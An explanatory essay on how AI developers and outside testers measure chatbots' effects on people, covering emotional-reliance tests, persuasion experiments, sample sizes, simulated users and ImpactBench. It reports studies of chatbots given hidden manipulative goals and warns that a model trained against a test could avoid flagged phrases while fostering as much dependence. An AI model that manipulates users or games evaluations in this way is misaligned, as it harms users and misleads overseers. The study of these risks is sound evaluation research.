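OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance measure the model's replies rather than the effects on users. In October 2025, when it updated ChatGPT's handling of sensitive conversations, OpenAI introduced a set of prompts to test whether a model breaks OpenAI's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. Another language model grades each reply, and the metric, "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that don't break the rules. OpenAI used it to compare the August version of the default model with the one it launched on 3 October.

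Clinicians who advised OpenAI helped define unhealthy attachment, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. OpenAI also trained the model to discourage exclusive attachment.

OpenAI's later tests have become more realistic. In August 2026, it added its first tests dedicated to users under 18. It also explained that it runs safety tests such as those on mental health at the model's lowest reasoning settings because most people use the model that way. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used difficult requests, some drawn from real use of its products and others written by human red teamers.

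None of these tests measures anything about a user afterwards. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT that it's the only one who understands them, and it replies kindly that friends matter too. That reply would presumably pass, but a grader can't tell from the transcript whether it would persuade the person to ring a friend or give them another reason to prefer ChatGPT to their friends.

In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, one of the long trials, a moderately warm chatbot produced the most attachment, while the extreme version put people off. A test that looks for obvious violations could therefore pass the moderate version and fail the extreme one.

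OpenAI could test whether a model's score on the automated emotional reliance test predicts how dependent people become on it. It could randomly assign consenting users to two versions of a model with different scores, then measure their dependence with the questionnaire from its trial with MIT. If the version with the better score left people less dependent, the automated test would be a reasonable substitute for studies with people for a while. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

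### Outside testers

The UK AI Security Institute has probably studied more people using AI than any developer has reported studying. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a member of its research team presented findings from nearly 100,000 participants. The team defines influence as getting someone to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't. This definition is broader than Google's threshold, which covers only beliefs and behaviour, and it lets the institute study attachment and persuasion together.

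Much of this work is published as research on models that are already on sale, such as the experiments with debaters and canvassers that Hackenburg and colleagues first released in June 2026. These experiments can change what developers and governments worry about, but none of the models involved had to pass them before release.

Outsiders who test a model before its release usually have too little time for a study like that. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute and Apollo Research, another outside tester, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper separates testers' access into how deeply they can examine the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. For most studies with people, time matters far more than depth. Researchers can study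 whether a chatbot changes people's minds without seeing its internal activity, but they need the same version to stay available until the last participant has finished.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests AI applications with people in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, launched in 2024. Testing has three levels: testers first check what an application can do, then red teamers attack it, and finally people use it under ordinary conditions, which NIST calls field testing. The pilot covered modest tasks, such as planning meals and discussing television programmes without revealing the plot. ARIA resembles the layered evaluation that Weidinger and colleagues proposed, because NIST can compare how one application performs at each level.

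However, ARIA has little direct effect on frontier releases, because organisations volunteer their applications and NIST has no power to block a release. ARIA is mainly useful to developers as a worked example of how to combine benchmarks, attacks and ordinary use in one evaluation.

When Google announced the results of Akbulut's persuasion research, King said the company was releasing all the materials needed to repeat it. Another developer could therefore run the same experiment on its own model and publish the result, which readers could compare with Gemini's if both models had the same instructions. King also said that Google planned to extend the work to audio, video, images and agents.

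### What the rules ask for

The strongest official pressure to use studies with people comes from the European Union. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess for their most capable models: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its examples of suitable evaluation methods include human uplift studies, benchmarks, red teaming and simulations.

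The Code doesn't require developers to test with people. It asks for evaluations that are at least "state of the art", so the published persuasion studies could gradually make simulated targets harder to defend, though the phrase is open to interpretation. Charnock and colleagues similarly complain that the Code calls for outside testers to get "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice.

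The Code has probably had some influence. Google added its manipulation threshold two months after the Code appeared, and its Gemini 3 Pro report uses the Code's term "systemic risk". OpenAI signed too, so it has to assess manipulation for the EU even though it removed persuasion from its own framework. Anthropic has also signed, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Signatories send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office but are allowed to publish just a summary, so a gap in a public system card doesn't prove that a company did nothing.

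US commitments are less specific about methods. In September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with the White House. In December, six of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

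None of these measures is a study of users. An auditor could recommend one, but a company can hire an auditor without committing to run one. If the auditors mainly check whether companies have followed their own frameworks, they will have little reason to object to a missing study, because even Google doesn't promise one in its framework.

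## Are studies with people too slow, costly or artificial to inform a release?

The strength of the practical case for testing without people depends mostly on what the study has to detect. Participants cost money, recruiting them takes time, and a paid participant with an imaginary problem isn't much like a real user. Simulated users are available immediately and don't need to be paid.

### Size and cost

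Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. They also try to recruit enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, which they call 80% power. For two equal groups, the standard formula is:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / effect size² ≈ 15.7 / effect size²

The effect size is measured in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on whether personalised AI scenarios make policy risks feel closer, was designed to detect an effect of 0.23. The formula gives 297 people per group, and its target was 300.

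The table applies the formula to that effect and to the two in Kalla's field experiment. The payment figures assume half an hour per person at $12 an hour. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an experiment on AI literacy and persuasion, paid that rate to people on Prolific, a company that supplies research participants. The figures leave out Prolific's fee and the researchers' salaries.

| Effect to detect | People per group | People in two groups | Payments |
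|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 (one open conversation) | 121 | 242 | $1,500 |
| 0.23 | 297 | 594 | $3,600 |
| 0.034 (eight weeks of covert argument) | 13,600 | 27,200 | $163,000 |

The last figure is far too low for a real study because it covers only half an hour per person, and the covert argument would last eight weeks. Paying each person for ten minutes every weekday would cost about $2.2 million. Prolific's *Your Models Are Outgrowing Your Evaluations* puts the company's pool at more than 200,000 people in 45 countries, so the study would also need to recruit about one in seven of them.

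Adjusting for people's earlier answers reduces the number of participants needed to 1 − r² of the original, where r is the correlation between answers before and after the study. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 36%, or about 4,900 people per group. A developer rarely needs a study that large to decide on a release. Google's threshold concerns substantial manipulation, and its study of Gemini 3 Pro, with 610 people, was big enough to detect an effect of about 0.25. A few thousand dollars in participant payments is a trivial sum for a company that trains frontier models.

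Stricter statistical standards require only moderately more participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a significance threshold of 0.005, which would raise the number of people per group from 121 to about 205. Keeping the usual threshold but requiring 95% power, as Vaccaro and colleagues do, would raise it to about 200. Doing both would raise it to about 306.

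Uplift trials are harder to make big enough. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such trials. The median trial they discussed had 110 participants. With two equal groups, a trial that size could reliably detect only effects above about half a standard deviation. Specialists are also expensive, and one interviewee studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

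Anthropic and Google have both used uplift trials in release decisions, so it matters whether a trial had enough statistical power to detect a dangerous effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects the pursuit of statistical power, arguing that nobody uses these trials for a yes-or-no decision. It recommends closely describing what participants do, which is useful for finding out why novices fail.

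### Speed

Much of the delay in published research comes after data collection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* collected its data from 26 to 31 July 2026 and appeared in August. *Train Yourself as an LLM* recruited 313 people in two days in December 2025 and came out the following April. Bean's medical trial appeared in a journal more than a year after its data were collected.

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and by 17 November it had released both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. At that pace, a paper that takes four months describes a model from one or two releases ago. But a developer can act on a result without waiting for a journal to publish it. SecureBio had 18 days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, which is enough time for a six-day experiment but not for an eight-week laboratory trial.

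The developer may also update the model partway through a study, as OpenAI did during SecureBio's test. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed a supposedly unchanged public model refusing more requests, but could no longer access the earlier version. Interviewees wanted developers to guarantee a fixed version throughout a study. A developer can easily do this in its own tests, if it is willing to repeat a short check when the final version differs from the one tested.

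Researchers can do most of the slow work before the model exists. They can write and pilot the questions, preregister the analysis and get ethical approval for a procedure, then run it on each new model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compared seven models from four developers this way and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Deliberate Lab, Google's open-source platform for live online experiments with people and language models, saves researchers from building new software for each study.

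A reused procedure still needs enough participants, though. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) ran a persuasion experiment with GPT-4o and 1,035 people, then repeated it with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people. Beliefs moved by nearly the same amount on average, 15.7 and 15.8 points out of 100. But because the repeat had so few people, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points, so one model could still shift beliefs by nearly a fifth more than the other.

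A developer can also skip the study when nothing relevant has changed. A version that only writes better code probably doesn't need a new test of emotional dependence, but one that remembers earlier conversations or speaks in a warmer voice probably does, even if its benchmark scores are the same. The developer should write down in advance which changes require a new study, because it will be tempting to skip one in the week before a launch.

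Studies of long-term use have to continue after release. Many companies already release products in phases, which one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out is a cheap opportunity for an experiment. If a company randomly assigns users to get a new memory feature in either March or May, researchers can compare the two groups in April. The comparison is biased if the keenest users get the feature first. The results also come too late for anyone already harmed, so this approach suits slow harms that a developer can still reverse, but not biological weapons or models whose weights anyone can download.

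### Realism and ethics

No ethics board would let researchers directly test some of the most important questions. They can't have a chatbot encourage someone's suicidal thoughts to find out whether that person gets worse. Shen and colleagues had approval to deceive participants about the chatbot's hidden goals, but they excluded self-harm, illegal activity and severe coercion, and they told everyone the truth afterwards. They acknowledge that their data may therefore underestimate manipulation when the stakes are higher.

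Researchers can make small stakes real. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, people received the book they chose, and Hackenburg and colleagues let people give away real bonus money, but participants in Google DeepMind's investment study divided an imaginary $1,000. People may give in more easily when they have nothing to lose than when their savings are at stake. The browser studies suggest this, because people using their own bank passwords were more careful. But someone with real debts may be more desperate and easier to mislead. Fictitious choices are decent evidence that one model is more persuasive than another, but they are a poor guide to how many people would lose money.

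Paid online samples can miss people who matter to a release decision. *The As-If Machine* required participants to have at least 100 earlier submissions on Prolific, a 98% approval rating and a desktop or laptop. Those rules keep out careless participants, but also people who only have a phone or are new to surveys. In Shen and colleagues' sample, the average age was 42, and 72% used AI frequently or daily. Frequent users may notice sooner than first-time users when a chatbot is misleading them, or they may trust it more. Adult panels also lack children and the determined attackers whom misuse studies are meant to represent.

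Participants can also use AI when they aren't supposed to. Keeping a control group away from it is already hard in uplift trials. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients on a placebo usually can't get the drug. Someone who has a chatbot write their half of a conversation does more damage, because the researcher is unknowingly paying for a simulated user. Researchers can block AI sites, lend people restricted laptops, or let them admit at the end that they broke the rules without losing their pay. All of these measures can still fail when participants are at home with a phone.

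Testing on staff is quicker, but it can miss how other people will use the product. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 17,000 messages from 214 educational chatbots and found that the educators who built them had tested them in ways that didn't match how people later used them. Even an imperfect sample of outsiders reveals this kind of mismatch better than the people who made the product do.

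### Can simulated users replace real ones?

The simulated patients in Bean's trial did much better than real participants, but they ran only on GPT-4o. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. Both groups played customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, such as booking a flight, with GPT-5.2 as the customer service agent.

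The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users tended to supply every detail at once and stay polite when things went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. A real customer might open with "I need help with a return" and leave the agent to ask for the rest.

Zhou and colleagues combined six kinds of similarity, including writing style, reactions to errors and ratings of the agent, into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best user simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall but only 45.1 for writing style. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users. In a small test, adding instructions based on the study's findings lowered one simulator's overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

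The errors run in both directions, so a developer can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria for the same kind of retail task. Simulated users overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. Switching to a different simulator changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. The simulators were least accurate for speakers of African American English and Indian English, which is a serious flaw in a test meant to identify the users an agent serves badly.

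Both studies measured whether an agent completes a task, and a simulator that predicts this well might still be useless for predicting what people come to believe. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) offers a broader check by reconstructing published experiments and testing whether simulated participants show the same effects as the original ones. This is a good idea, but a model may reproduce a famous result because it appeared in the training data. Unpublished experiments would be a fairer test.

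### Automated tests of human impact

Another option is to have people talk to the model but automate the measurement. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, people asked GPT-4o everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief before and after. Some talked to a version with a hidden goal. The researchers then applied earlier methods of detecting manipulation to the transcripts. Eight of the nine resulting scores had no significant correlation with how much people's beliefs had changed. The exception, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

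Asking a model to predict the change directly worked better. Four models read each conversation and the person's starting belief, then estimated the final belief. Their predictions had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real changes, but even GPT-4o, the best of them, was off by 14.3 points on average. Predicting that nobody would change their mind would have been almost as accurate, since the average belief moved by just under 16 points. Llama 3.1 was slightly less accurate than this no-change prediction.

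A developer mostly needs to know the average effect on a group, where individual errors partly cancel out. The models' average errors ranged from 1.3 points too low to 2.8 points too high. That might be accurate enough to flag a model that shifts beliefs by 12 points, but not to detect a shift of 1 point. The main test also used conversations with only one persuader, GPT-4o, so the predictions may not hold for a model that persuades differently.

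The most ambitious automated test so far is ImpactBench, which a team led from the MIT Media Lab published in October 2026 (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*). The team turned 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks into 809 measures of a model's behaviour. Some measure helpful behaviour, such as encouraging a student to reason independently, and others measure harmful behaviour, such as discouraging someone from seeing friends. Claude Sonnet 5 played a teenager or an adult in conversations of up to six turns, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the behaviour occurred.

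Across 48,540 conversations, ten models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. Claude first asked for the student's own ideas but wrote the whole essay when pressed.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues checked ImpactBench against experts' opinions of the transcripts. Nineteen outside experts reviewed 18 of the 809 measures, and the judge model agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases. Only four measures had the several reviewers per conversation needed for a majority, so that figure may come from as few as 36 conversations. On those four measures, pairs of experts agreed between 44% and 73% of the time. A better judge model can't resolve the experts' disagreement about what counts.

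ImpactBench hasn't been validated against what happens to users, and the ImpactBench paper says that passing a test of support for autonomy doesn't show that anyone becomes more autonomous. The failure rates also don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because internal reviewers judged that the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71% of the conversations they sampled.

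Researchers could begin to validate it by testing Kirk and colleagues' five versions of Llama 3.1 with its measures of emotional dependence and checking whether the scores match how attached people became to each version. Several of the measures detect pet names and declarations of love, so the warmest version might well score worst, although people became most attached to a moderately warm one.

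### Screening with machines, calibrating with people

The sensible compromise is to test in stages. Automated tests run on every version of a model, and a short experiment with people follows if the score is worrying or the model has changed in a relevant way. Longer studies continue after release. Zhou and colleagues recommend that evaluators of agents do something similar. They would use simulators to compare the agents broadly, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and report whether the ranking stays the same.

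Developers can also use the human studies to calibrate the automated test, as Ibrahim and colleagues proposed. In an invented example, three earlier models scored 20, 30 and 40 on an automated manipulation test and shifted people's beliefs by 4, 6 and 8 points in experiments. A new model scores 30, so the developer predicts a shift of 6 points. This is below the developer's threshold of 10, so it releases the model without a new experiment.

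This fails if the relationship between the automated test's score and the model's effect on people has changed. Suppose the new model uses no more manipulative tactics than the old one but makes far more factual claims, and actually shifts beliefs by 12 points. The test counts only tactics, so it misses the increase. Something like this is quite likely, because the number of claims predicted persuasion in Hackenburg's experiments, while the number of tactics mostly didn't predict it in Google DeepMind's.

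The UK AI Security Institute, which calls uplift trials slow and expensive, found a similar problem when it built an automated substitute for them. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes a test that asked models from late 2024 for instructions to genetically modify a petunia. An automated grader passed 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview. When experts checked a small sample of passing answers from the models tested, they marked down more than 70% of them, often because the answer did not name a specific piece of DNA that the scoring guide required. Such problems tend to come to light only when a new generation of models writes more detailed answers, the institute notes, so a grader calibrated on older models can misjudge newer ones.

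A developer that studies people only when the automated score is high will miss dangerous models that score low. It should also run the experiment on some models that pass, chosen at random or at every major new generation. In the invented example, distinguishing a 12-point shift from a 6-point one would take about 211 people per group, if individual changes vary as much as they did in Shen's experiment. At the earlier rate, paying the participants would cost about $2,500, and the study could be finished in a week.

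Training can also make test scores a poor guide to how a model affects people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that developers could use failures on tests like theirs to improve models. This may help, but a model trained against the test might also learn to avoid the phrases the judge flags while encouraging just as much dependence. A better score after such training is a reason to repeat the study with people.
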